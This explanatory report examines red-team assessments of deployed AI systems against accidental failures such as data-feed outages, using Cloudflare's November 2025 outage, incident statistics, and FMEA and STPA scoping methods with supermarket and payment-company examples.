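# Red-team assessment of deployed AI systems against realistic failures such as data-feed outages

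## What is a red-team assessment of a deployed AI system?

A red-team assessment is a planned exercise in which a team with some independence from a system's developers tries to make the system fail and reports the results. The practice began in military planning and reached artificial intelligence through computer security. A *deployed* AI system is one already in daily use, where its output can cause a bank to decline a payment or a car to brake. Such a system can fail without being attacked. For example, a supplier's server can go down or a file can arrive a day late, and the software keeps running on whatever data it still has.

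### The model and the system around it

A supermarket might use machine learning to decide how much ice cream to order. The *model* is the trained mathematical function that computes a forecast of tomorrow's sales from numerical inputs. The *AI system* is the model together with its data pipeline, its software, the people who operate it and the procedures they follow. In the supermarket, the system includes the link to the tills, the program that turns a forecast into an order, and the manager who can overrule the order. Testers who have only the model can check how good its forecasts are, but not whether the manager would notice a bad one.

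The forecast depends partly on the weather. A weather service sends the supermarket new figures every hour. This continuing supply of data from outside the model is a *data feed*, which can also come from a sensor or a database. A *feature* is a variable that the model uses to make its prediction, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature.

If the temperature is missing one morning, many models cannot run, so the software fills in a substitute, such as the average for the month. This is called *imputation*. The choice of substitute matters because zero, a common default, would mean a freezing day in July if the temperature is in Celsius. The supermarket could also stop using the model for the day and have the manager repeat last Tuesday's order. This would be a *fallback*, which is whatever takes over when normal operation is impossible, such as a simpler rule, an older model, a human or a safe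 stop.

Suppose the weather service goes down for a week in summer. During this *feed outage*, the software keeps reusing the last temperature it received, from a cool, rainy Sunday. This is *stale data*, which is valid in format but older than the system assumes. Orders still go out on time and look normal, even as the freezers empty during a heat wave. This is a *silent failure*, in which a system keeps producing normal-looking output and raises no alarm. An automatic check that orders had gone out would find nothing wrong all week.

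### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in the early 19th century, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea of a red team back to this game. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organization, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military was formally using the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

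By 2003 the military used "red teaming" to mean much more than playing the enemy. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, distinguishes among surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates who criticize their own side's plans, and advisers who supply independent judgment. In each case, an organization sets up a team to challenge its own plans and assumptions. One example is a Navy program, dating from the early 1970s, that looks for possible vulnerabilities in missile submarines. Its staff judge threats by physics and operational feasibility and do not try to think like a particular enemy.

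Some red teams had no enemy to imitate. In 2003, NASA called on flight-science experts to serve on a red team for the entry, descent and landing of its Mars rovers, according to its *Mars Exploration Rover Flight Operations Technical Consultation*.

Red-teaming took a narrower form in computer security. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team first looked for conventional security holes and ways to evade machine-learning classifiers, and that by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative products. The term reached a wider public in August 2023, when thousands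 of visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON tried to get eight language models to misbehave. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an article from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, reports that some experts object that such prompting is more like stress-testing software than red-teaming as security professionals know it.

### The dispute over the term

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorized to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an organization's defenses. The group aims to improve security by demonstrating what successful attacks would do and which defenses work. Under the glossary's definition, a *red team exercise* must reflect real-world conditions but still involves a simulated adversary. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, follows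 the first definition in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which announced SABER, a program for red-teaming military AI.

Yet the same NIST glossary also defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, without mentioning an adversary, as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often carried out under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. The wording matches the first sentence of a definition in the 2023 US executive order on AI (since revoked), which Feffer and colleagues reproduce. The executive order added that red teams mostly use adversarial methods, and its examples of flaws included "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". An ice-cream order that goes wrong because a data feed has failed seems to fit that description.

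Practitioners also define red-teaming differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a contractor described the job as simulating hackers to find security flaws, while a risk-management expert described it as testing an AI in advance so that it does not produce harmful content.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for keeping the attacker in the definition of red-teaming. It calls emulating adversaries the defining feature, mostly for practical reasons. Red-teaming is expensive and an enormous number of things could go wrong, so a team can use a profile of a real attacker's goals, resources and habitual techniques to decide what to leave out. The profile also keeps the tests realistic. Many researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) never check whether the attacker could have found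 the same material with a web search.

Accountability is the other half of their case. Before a cyber red team starts, it agrees on rules of engagement with its host: the scope, the threat, the legal protections, and who must report what to whom. AI red teams often skip this. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams, and none of the AI papers reported a stage of preparation before the engagement. (The cyber teams had their own gap, since none of their papers described the exploitation of an AI component.)

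CSET also warns that if "red-teaming" covers every kind of AI test, a legal requirement to do it is wide open to interpretation. It recommends a shared definition that covers safety as well as security, so it only partly agrees with those who define the term narrowly. Feffer and colleagues examined six public exercises and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria. In some, testers under time limits kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. They argue that treating such a vague practice as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

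Majumdar and colleagues see the red team's job as asking what an organization did, or neglected to do, "that could lead to failure under real-world conditions". Imitating an attacker is only one way to find out. They divide the work into two levels. Micro-level red teaming probes the model for its limits and for unexpected behavior. Macro-level red teaming examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Their main argument for the macro level is that AI failures can stem from decisions people made long before anyone wrote code. A team that attacks only the finished model starts too late to catch those decisions and doesn't look where they were made.

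Several of the weaknesses they list can cause failures without an attacker. Relying on external data sources creates single points of failure. Systems that depend on outside services need fallbacks and circuit breakers, which are software that stops sending requests to a failing service. They want the team to check for *graceful degradation* when an update goes wrong, meaning that the system loses some functions but keeps the rest. The same check suits a faulty data feed. They would also have the red team examine the alarms, because many organizations track basic technical measures and miss a slow decline in output quality.

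Other accounts of red-teaming go partway toward including failures without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's framework "does not assume adversarial intent", and their team plays both scammers and ordinary users who run into failures by accident. But the framework still includes an actor, who is a person, so a dead server does not fit it well. At the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, define the practice as third-party evaluation of both safety and security. In the NIST usage they cite, security concerns intentional harm, while safety covers harm whether or not it is intended. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that caused several deaths in the 1980s. Nobody had tampered with it, but its software could carry out operations in the wrong order.

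Sinha and colleagues, like Majumdar and colleagues, insist that teams should test systems and not models alone, because components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. The two camps disagree about which causes of failure count.

Majumdar and colleagues argue for the wider view but report no experiment, so they cannot show that broad assessments find more than narrow ones. They admit that their scheme needs a lot of coordination and lacks tools, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI. A more serious problem is that a broad assessment has no natural stopping point, because every possible failure is in scope. Limited resources are a reason to choose tests carefully, but testers do not need to imagine an attacker to do that. If a supplier's records show that its weather service failed four times last year, the supermarket's testers have as good a reason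 to test for that failure as they would have for a theft if they knew a thief's habits.

International standards bodies may formally settle the definition. In April 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming that will include definitions and cover all types of AI system (ISO/IEC, 2025). The specification was still under development in January 2026, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), an overview by the testing and certification company SGS. The overview lists robustness among the specification's concerns, along with security and misuse.

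This report uses "red-team assessment" in the wider sense from here on, because only that sense covers accidental outages. Whether an attacker cuts the weather feed or a technician unplugs the wrong cable, the supermarket's software and manager must work without temperature data. Accidents can be large, as when an oversized data file for a bot-detection model disrupted the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. But an attacker can do more damage by waiting for the hottest week of the year or by sending false temperatures that look right, so an assessment of accidents does not replace a security test.

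When a red team does not simulate an attacker, its position in the organization distinguishes it from other testers. The Defense Science Board found that red teams fail when the organization "captures" them and they begin to guess what the sponsor wants to hear. They also fail when they are so far removed from the decision that nobody uses their findings. The board recommends that red teams be independent but accountable, have the backing of senior management, and stay in close contact with the people whose work they challenge. Microsoft similarly separates the roles, with the red team identifying risks and the product teams developing the fixes.

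### Neighboring kinds of test

Four established practices overlap with red-team assessment. A University at Albany glossary (2019) defines penetration testing as testing in which authorized evaluators mimic real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network. A robustness benchmark measures how well a model copes with a fixed set of altered inputs, such as blurred photographs. Chaos engineering means breaking parts of a running service on purpose. Acceptance testing is the check a customer makes before taking delivery.

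| Practice | Who does it | What they vary | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Authorized security testers | Routes past the security features | Weaknesses that an intruder could use |
| Robustness benchmark | Researchers or developers, usually on the model alone | Inputs, in ways fixed beforehand | A score for comparing models |
| Chaos engineering | Usually the engineers who run the service | Servers, connections and delays in the running service | Evidence on whether the service keeps working |
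| Acceptance testing | The customer or future users | Cases drawn from the agreed requirements | A pass or a fail |
| Red-team assessment | A team with some independence from the developers | Any plausible condition of real use, including data, software and staffing | An account of how the system failed, who noticed and what followed |

Anyone can repeat a benchmark, but benchmarks measure only harms that somebody has already thought of, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. Majumdar and colleagues liken red teaming to acceptance tests, which have a similar limit. The supermarket's system could fully meet a requirement such as "forecasts within 10% of actual sales" on the day it is delivered without ever being tested with the temperature data missing.

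Chaos engineering is the practice closest to this kind of red-team assessment. It relies on *fault injection*, deliberately introducing a fault into a system to observe its response, and a red team does the same to simulate an outage. The two differ mainly in what they examine afterwards. Chaos engineers typically check whether a service stays up and answers quickly, although careful ones also track a business measure. With the weather feed cut, the supermarket's ordering service would still have answered every request on time. A red team would also read the orders and ask the manager on which day she would have noticed a problem and called someone about it.

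## How do data failures disable AI systems in practice?

On November 18, 2025, a faulty data file for a machine-learning model stopped most of the traffic through Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. Nobody had attacked the company, and the model was not at fault. X, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the services that became hard to reach. Cloudflare (2025) published a step-by-step account of the failure the same day.

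### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare speeds up its customers' websites and protects them from attacks. Every visitor's request passes through a program called the core proxy, which runs security checks. One check uses a machine-learning model to give the request a *bot score*, an estimate of whether it came from a person or an automated program. Customers can use the scores to decide which bots to let in.

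A *feature file* lists the features the model uses. Bot operators keep changing their tactics, so Cloudflare builds a new file every five minutes and sends it to all the machines on its network.

At 11:05 UTC that day, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file. The change let users see details of some underlying tables that they already had the right to read. The query that built the feature file looked up columns by table name without specifying a database, so it began finding the same columns a second time in the underlying tables, and the file filled up with duplicates.

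The proxy software set aside memory for at most 200 features, which left plenty of room for a model that used about 60. The bad file contained more than 200, and the software failed. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features. It does not explain the difference.)

The network kept recovering because engineers were rolling out the new permissions gradually across a cluster of database machines, and the query could run on any part of the cluster. If it ran on an updated part, it produced a bad file and the network failed. Five minutes later it might run on a part with the old permissions and produce a good file, which would bring the network back. In outside measurements from ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), a test of a single service could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Once the whole cluster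 had the new permissions, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

Internal errors do not usually come and go like this, so staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. Then its status page, which runs entirely on outside infrastructure, went down too. This was a coincidence, but some staff thought an attacker might be targeting both the network and the status page. The first symptoms also misled staff because they seemed to come from Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the proxy.

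| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' websites (elsewhere Cloudflare gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem, and staff start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Staff route two internal services around the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | Confident that the feature file is the trigger, staff concentrate on restoring an older version |
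| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and test the old one |
| 14:30 | A good file goes out worldwide, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

The *detection delay* is the time from the start of a fault until a responsible person or system detects it. Here it was only three minutes, counting from the first errors in the timeline. Finding the cause took another two hours. A check on the number of rows in the feature file would probably have pointed to it much sooner.

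Cloudflare's own security systems also kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed along with the proxy. ThousandEyes saw some customers redirect their traffic around Cloudflare from 11:48, when the company publicly acknowledged the problem. This restored their websites but removed Cloudflare's bot protection.

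### One bad file, two kinds of failure

At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of the proxy, FL, to a newer one, FL2. Both versions received the bad files, so the outage provided an unplanned comparison between them.

FL2 crashed because its code did not handle the error when the features failed to load, so visitors saw an error page. FL kept running and showed no errors, but it could not compute the scores correctly and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. On Cloudflare's scale, a low score marks a likely bot. Customers who had rules to block bots would therefore have turned away many real people, while customers whose rules did not use the scores saw no effect.

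The comparison is limited because Cloudflare did not randomly assign customers to the two versions and does not report how many visitors FL wrongly blocked. That number would be hard to produce, since a blocked person can look just like a blocked bot in a log.

Which failure was worse depends on the customer. FL was clearly better for a website that ignored the bot scores, and Cloudflare took advantage of this at 13:05 by switching two internal services to an older version of the proxy, where the damage was smaller. An online shop that blocked bots would have lost sales under either version, but under FL2 its owner could at least see an error page. If every customer had still been on FL, the number of server errors might have stayed close to normal, and Cloudflare might have first learned of the problem from shoppers' complaints.

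The zero caused the damage in FL. Like a temperature of zero recorded in July, it looked like a real measurement, and the customers' rules could not distinguish "certainly a bot" from "no idea".

Another failure that day was closer to an ordinary feed outage. Cloudflare's email-security product temporarily lost access to a source of IP reputation data, which rates internet addresses by past behavior. Email still arrived, but the product became less accurate at detecting spam, and some checks for newly created domains did not run. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers but did not report how much accuracy fell.

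### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare announced its first remedies on the day of the outage. It said it would check the configuration files it generates as strictly as user input. It would also add more switches for turning off features worldwide, prevent error reports from overloading its machines, and review how each proxy module behaves when errors occur.

On December 5 another configuration change caused a second outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The company then put the repairs ahead of all other work. Its plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identified two places where better software could have contained the November failure. The software that read the feature file could have switched to default values that engineers had already validated. When the bot module failed, the proxy could have let traffic through without a proper score.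 Cloudflare also acknowledged that it released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes to the entire network within seconds.

Cloudflare's follow-up, *Code Orange*, says the work was complete by May 2026. Most configuration changes now go out gradually, and an automatic system reverses them if it detects trouble. If a new feature file is unreadable, the software keeps using the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no old file, traffic passes without the bot check ("fail open"). Staff also have backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on April 7, 2026.

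Failing stale, or continuing to use the last good file, would have prevented most of the damage in November, when that file was only minutes old. But a system running on stale data doesn't crash, so the failure can go unnoticed unless something tracks the file's age. Cloudflare refreshes the file so often because bots change, so an old file should become less useful with time, though Cloudflare does not report how quickly. A red team could measure this by leaving the old file in place for a week in a test environment and counting how many bots get through.

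### A catalogue of data faults

Duplicated rows are only one kind of data failure. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) sorts pipeline failures into six classes, mostly by where they arise: bad data, changes to table structure, changes at the source, infrastructure, job scheduling, and model handling. This helps engineers repair faults, but a red team can start from what reaches the model, since different causes can have the same result. For example, a revoked password and a broken network connection can both leave the same column empty, and a tester can imitate either by emptying it.

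The table below uses this second approach, with examples from the supermarket's ice-cream forecast.

| Fault | Example | Usual symptom | Loud or silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No temperature arrives | A crash, or a forecast that uses a substitute value | Loud if the software insists on a value, silent if it fills one in |
| Stale | Sunday's temperature arrives all week | Forecasts stop following the weather | Silent |
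| Partial | A quarter of the tills send no sales figures | Forecasts are too low | Usually silent |
| Duplicated | Yesterday's sales load twice | Forecasts are too high, or a file becomes too big | Silent until the data exceed a limit |
| Changed format or unit | A supplier renames a column, or sends Fahrenheit for Celsius | An error message for the new name, absurd forecasts for the new unit | Often loud for format, often silent for units |
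| Plausible but wrong | The temperature is for another city | Forecasts look normal but are less accurate | Silent |

The last column gives only the usual case. Cloudflare's duplicated rows made one version of the proxy fail visibly and the other fail silently, so a team has to test the particular system to find out how it will fail.

Real examples are easy to find for most rows. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops and technology companies. One team's model began to process far fewer cases, which was the only reason the team found that a feature was arriving empty. At another company, a table failed to refresh, and a second table that drew on it was missing part of its data. A third team took a few months to realize that one of its own filters was discarding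 a quarter of the data.

Format faults can also go undetected at the point where they would be easiest to catch. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft service that let customers upload data to adapt a language model. The upload program did not check the format, so it accepted a malformed dataset and passed it to other services, where the job failed.

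Data that are wrong but plausible are the hardest for automatic checks to catch. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* gives the example of wind and rain moving image sensors after installation. The sensors still send valid images, but of a slightly different scene from the one the developers intended, so a rule that rejects missing or unreadable images would accept them.

Silent failures are common in machine learning because a model can turn almost any set of numbers into a prediction. In *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, Huyen (2022) notes that users of a translation service notice immediately when it returns nothing, but may never find out that a translation is wrong if they cannot read the language.

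Even a team that monitors its model can mistake an internal error for a change in the outside world. Huyen notes that many apparent changes are internal errors, such as missing values that the software has filled in incorrectly. A drop in predicted ice-cream sales could mean a cold spell or a broken feed. In one case Leest and colleagues describe, the predictions changed for every group of customers at once, though in different ways. The team took this as an early hint of an internal fault, and the cause turned out to be an outage in an upstream system.

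The team could also wait to see whether the predictions were correct, but this can take a long time. Huyen gives the example of card fraud, where customers typically have one to three months to dispute a payment. If a fraud model loses an important feed today, the full losses may not be visible for months.

### How common are these failures?

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most of the outages had little to do with machine learning itself and arose more from the difficulty of making many computers work together. Huyen reports that 60 of the 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as a scheduler error or a program that joined data from several sources incorrectly.

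These figures do not count data faults separately. A badly joined table is a data fault but counts here as an ordinary software problem, whereas Huyen puts problems with collecting and processing data among the failures specific to machine learning. The categories also seem to be unstable. McGlohon (2021), another Google engineer, summarizes the same study in slides for *Demystifying ML in Production* as 30% "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems", which does not quite match 60 out of 96. The study also covers only one pipeline, in the years before large language models became widely used. Its percentages have held up less well than its broad finding that the systems around a model fail more often than the model itself.

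*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a Microsoft study, classified all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a platform that mainly runs language models. About 60% came from the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model, mostly because requests took too long or the hardware ran out of capacity. Infrastructure accounted for 20%, model configuration for 16% and operational mistakes for 4%. Failures to fetch an input, the category closest to a feed outage, made up about 6% of the engine failures, or roughly six incidents (4% of the total).

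Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 and examined the causes of the severe ones. They traced 6.7% of these to code that did not properly check the format of data or handle missing data. The largest categories of causes were infrastructure (27.2%) and configuration (24.5%). Microsoft did not let them publish the number of incidents behind these percentages.

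In both studies, only a small minority of severe incidents clearly involved missing or malformed input. In the focus groups held by Leest and colleagues, however, data integrity problems were the dominant kind of failure and came up in six of the seven sessions. That figure counts conversations rather than incidents, and people who volunteer to discuss monitoring may have had more trouble than most. But the findings probably differ mainly because Microsoft's engineers run the platform, while most of the practitioners in the focus groups depend on data from other teams or companies. If the supermarket sent a week-old temperature to a language model on Microsoft's platform, the model would answer promptly and the platform would record no incident.

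A large provider's low share of data faults should therefore not reassure a team that buys its model, because those statistics don't include the team's own data feeds.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners. Seventy percent had encountered problems with a system in operation, and the most common theme, at 38%, was a decline in the accuracy or correctness of its output. This theme does not separate data faults from real changes in the world. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production had no monitoring.

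Even with monitoring, people often notice failures before the alarms do. On the platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, automatic alarms caught about 74% of the severe incidents before a customer reported them. In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. This was partly because many of the AI services were still in development, and partly because the alarms were often adapted from tools for other kinds of software. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned invalid output without any error, and users often spotted the problem.

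Public counts of outages have an even stronger bias toward loud failures, because people report a website that won't load far more readily than a slightly worse recommendation. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) summarizes figures from the internet-measurement company Ookla, which tracks disruptions through user reports. A significant share of AI downtime came from cloud providers rather than the models. One fault at Amazon's cloud service on October 20, 2025 produced more than 315,000 reports in the United States. This was a *common-cause failure*, a single event that disables several parts, or many systems, at once. Such figures help in judging how many services could go down together.

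*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* argues that the number of incidents in an AI incident database reflects how widely people use a technology, reporting delays and media coverage, as well as how often harm occurs. The paper tested this on self-driving cars, for which California requires companies to report incidents. It used a public incident database to try to identify when risk rose or fell, and compared the results with the periods found in the mandatory reports. The two agreed hardly more often than chance would predict.

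No source here reports how often data feeds fail, for example in outages per feed per year. For a particular system, the supplier's outage history and the team's own logs are better evidence than any of these percentages, though these also omit faults that nobody has noticed. For example, the team with the faulty filter could have searched its incident records during those first few months and found nothing wrong.

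## How is the scope of an assessment set?

Scoping an assessment means choosing the few failures worth causing and agreeing beforehand on what would count as a good or bad result.

A hypothetical payment company screens card payments for online shops. A model gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 100. The company approves payments with low scores, declines those with high scores and sends the rest to human reviewers. Several of the model's features come from a *device-data feed* provided by an outside supplier, which recognizes the phone or computer a customer is paying from and reports, for example, how many times the customer has used it before. If the model stops running, a simple rule based on the amount and the card's history takes over.

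### From the decision to the harms

The team starts by writing down the decision that the assessment must inform, phrased as a question specific enough for test results to settle, which "Is the model robust?" is not. For example, the team could ask whether the model may keep approving payments automatically while device data are missing, and for how long. That question implies most of the measurements: how much extra fraud gets through, how many honest customers the company turns away, and how soon somebody notices.

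The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses a table for this step, the Integrated Decision Support Key, which lists a program's critical decisions alongside the test data each one requires. The program manager draws it up with the chief engineer and the testers, and updates it as the design changes. The department also wants testers to mark each activity as a single event, a repeated one or a near-continuous one. This makes schedules more realistic, since developers often train several models before they get a satisfactory one. If no possible result of a test would change any decision in the table, the team can probably drop the test.

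The team next sets the system boundary, which separates what it will test from what it will take as given. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, describes an eight-step method from Sandia National Laboratories that sets the goal and scope first, even before choosing team members. The paper includes the data pipeline in the scope because that is generally where a tester can affect a model. At the payment company, the boundary should include the code that fills in missing values, the reviewers and the simple rule. The supplier's servers stay outside because the company has no right to break them, but the team can imitate their failure at the point where the data arrive.

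The fallback is easy to leave out of the scope. The Department of Defense discusses *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor continually chooses between the model and a less capable but more dependable substitute. This arrangement can fail in new ways, so testers have to check that the monitor detects when the model is undependable, that switching works in both directions, and that the substitute does its job adequately. If the substitute is a person, testers also have to consider that person's attention, fatigue and response time.

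A contract can unintentionally narrow the scope of an assessment. The department warns that standard wording about "data" may not cover a model's training data, and wording about "software" may not cover the model. A company that buys its model should check the contract before planning tests that need the training data or the model.

The team then lists every feed inside the boundary.

| Feed | Owner | Update rate | Users |
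|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | The shops | With every payment | Model, reviewers, simple rule |
| Device data | Outside supplier | With every payment | Model, reviewers |
| Card history | The company's data team | Hourly | Model, reviewers, simple rule |
| Disputed payments | Customers' banks | Daily, but often months after the payment | Retraining, fraud reports |

The owner is the person to call in an outage, and often the person whose permission the team needs. The update rate determines when data count as stale. For example, card history from 40 minutes ago is normal, but device data that old belong to some other payment. The last column is the most likely to contain a surprise. Here the reviewers, who are supposed to handle the cases the model cannot decide, look at the same device data as the model, so one outage would weaken both.

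Finally, the team identifies the harms that matter and the people who would suffer them. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), by staff of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes doing this for a prototype hospital robot. The robot finds a patient, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. Two hazards stood out. The robot could mistake one patient for another, and the wrong person could then receive treatment. It could also get lost, which would usually cause only delay but which the team expected to happen often. The team also counted wasting people's time as a harm, because a robot that annoys clinicians will not stay in use. A conventional safety analysis might have left that harm out.

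People can agree on a list of harms and still disagree about their importance. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) reports a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University about drones guarding a base. The defenders and the attackers listed the same four losses, but the defenders ranked loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers ranked loss of information first. A fraud department and a sales department could easily disagree in the same way about declined payments, and it is better to find such disagreements before ranking any harms.

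### Two ways to find scenarios

A scenario is a particular failure in particular circumstances, such as losing all device data for six hours on the busiest shopping day of the year. A catalogue of data faults can suggest scenarios, but the team still has to work out where each fault could occur and what would follow.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which the US military developed in the 1940s, engineers go through a system part by part and list the ways each part can fail, the effects on everything else, and how anyone would notice. For the device-data feed, the list might begin like this.

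| Failure mode | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|
| No data arrive | The software fills in zero previous uses, so every device looks new and scores rise | The review queue grows |
| Data arrive after the model has to decide | The same, but only at busy times | Perhaps nobody does |
| Data are missing for one brand of phone | The company declines too many of that brand's owners | Complaints, after some weeks |
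| The supplier repeats old answers | A thief's new phone looks familiar, so fraud gets through | Disputed payments, after some months |

Writing down every way the feed could fail is tedious, but few people would think of the one brand of phone without doing it.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with the losses that analysts want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analysts then draw the system as a set of controllers, human or software, that give commands and receive feedback. Next they look for *unsafe control actions*. A controller can act unsafely by failing to give a needed command, giving one when it is dangerous, giving one at the wrong time, or keeping one in force for too long or not long enough. Finally, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe action.

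At the payment company, the loss is stolen money and the hazard is that the system approves fraudulent payments. The controllers include the model and the fraud manager, who sets the score above which a payment goes to review. Suppose the device feed fails on a Friday evening. Scores rise, the review queue overflows, and the manager sensibly raises the threshold so that honest customers can pay. The feed comes back during the night and scores return to normal, but nobody lowers the threshold. All weekend the company approves payments it would usually have checked.

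An engineer doing an FMEA could easily miss this, because most of the money disappears without any part breaking. The feed and the model both work, and the manager made a reasonable choice on Friday. An analyst doing an STPA might list "device data missing" as one cause of a bad decision and never think about phone brands. An FMEA can include a row for the manager, and an STPA can cover the details of a feed if the analyst takes the time, but teams run out of time, and the method influences where they spend it. For feed outages, it is reasonable to use FMEA on the feeds themselves and STPA on the people and software that act on the data.

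Assessors can also set the scope using an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is good enough for its purpose. The Department of Defense suggests using one to define a set of possible failure modes. If the payment company claims that "reviewers can work without device data" but has no evidence for it, that claim is an obvious one to test.

The wargame at Carnegie Mellon used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security. Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, and some of the attackers' ideas support this because they could also happen without an enemy. Sensor failures could trigger a drone's fail-safes, bad weather could lead to a collision with a building, and alerts from many drones could overwhelm the single human operator. The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system and 10 were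 at least partly successful. The exercise is good evidence that people can use STPA to scope an assessment of an AI system, but it had no comparison group using FMEA or plain brainstorming, so it does not show whether STPA helps them find more.

### Ranking the scenarios

The list of failure scenarios is by now too long to test in full. Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) traditionally score each failure from 1 to 10 for likelihood, harm and difficulty of detection, multiply the three scores, and work down from the highest product. This can put scenarios in the wrong order, even though the procedure looks objective.

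The scores are only ranks, so a failure rated 8 for likelihood is expected more often than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as often. The following two scenarios for the payment company have the same detection score to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Brief feed outage | Threshold left too high |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 8 | 2 |
| Harm score | 3 | 9 |
| Detection score | 5 | 5 |
| Product | 120 | 90 |
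| Actual frequency | Once a month | Once in five years |
| Actual cost each time | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Expected cost per year | $12,000 | $200,000 |

The brief outage scores higher than the forgotten threshold, even though the forgotten threshold costs about 17 times as much per year. The scoring was careful, but the 10-point scales reduce a thousandfold difference in cost to the difference between 3 and 9.

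Scoring detection causes a further problem, because the harm from a silent failure depends on how long it lasts. If a fault costs $500 an hour, the company loses $500 if someone fixes it within an hour and $252,000 if nobody notices for three weeks. The loss grows by a factor of 504, but a detection score can contribute a factor of 10 at most. The score can also count late discovery twice, if whoever scored the harm already assumed it. In 2019, American and German carmakers' associations stopped multiplying the scores in their joint FMEA handbook and adopted a table that gives the most weight to severity.

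A team can avoid much of this by estimating in real units, even roughly, such as outages per year from the supplier's records, dollars lost per hour, and hours until someone notices. It can also decide to test any scenario whose harm would exceed a set level, however unlikely the scenario seems. Detectability helps the team decide what to do about a failure. Engineers already know about an outage that is frequent and easy to notice, and they should repair it, but if an outage goes unnoticed, a test may be the only way to learn how much damage it does. Wide disagreement is another reason to test. If one colleague estimates the cost at $1,000 and another at $1 million, a day of testing is probably more useful than another meeting about the score.

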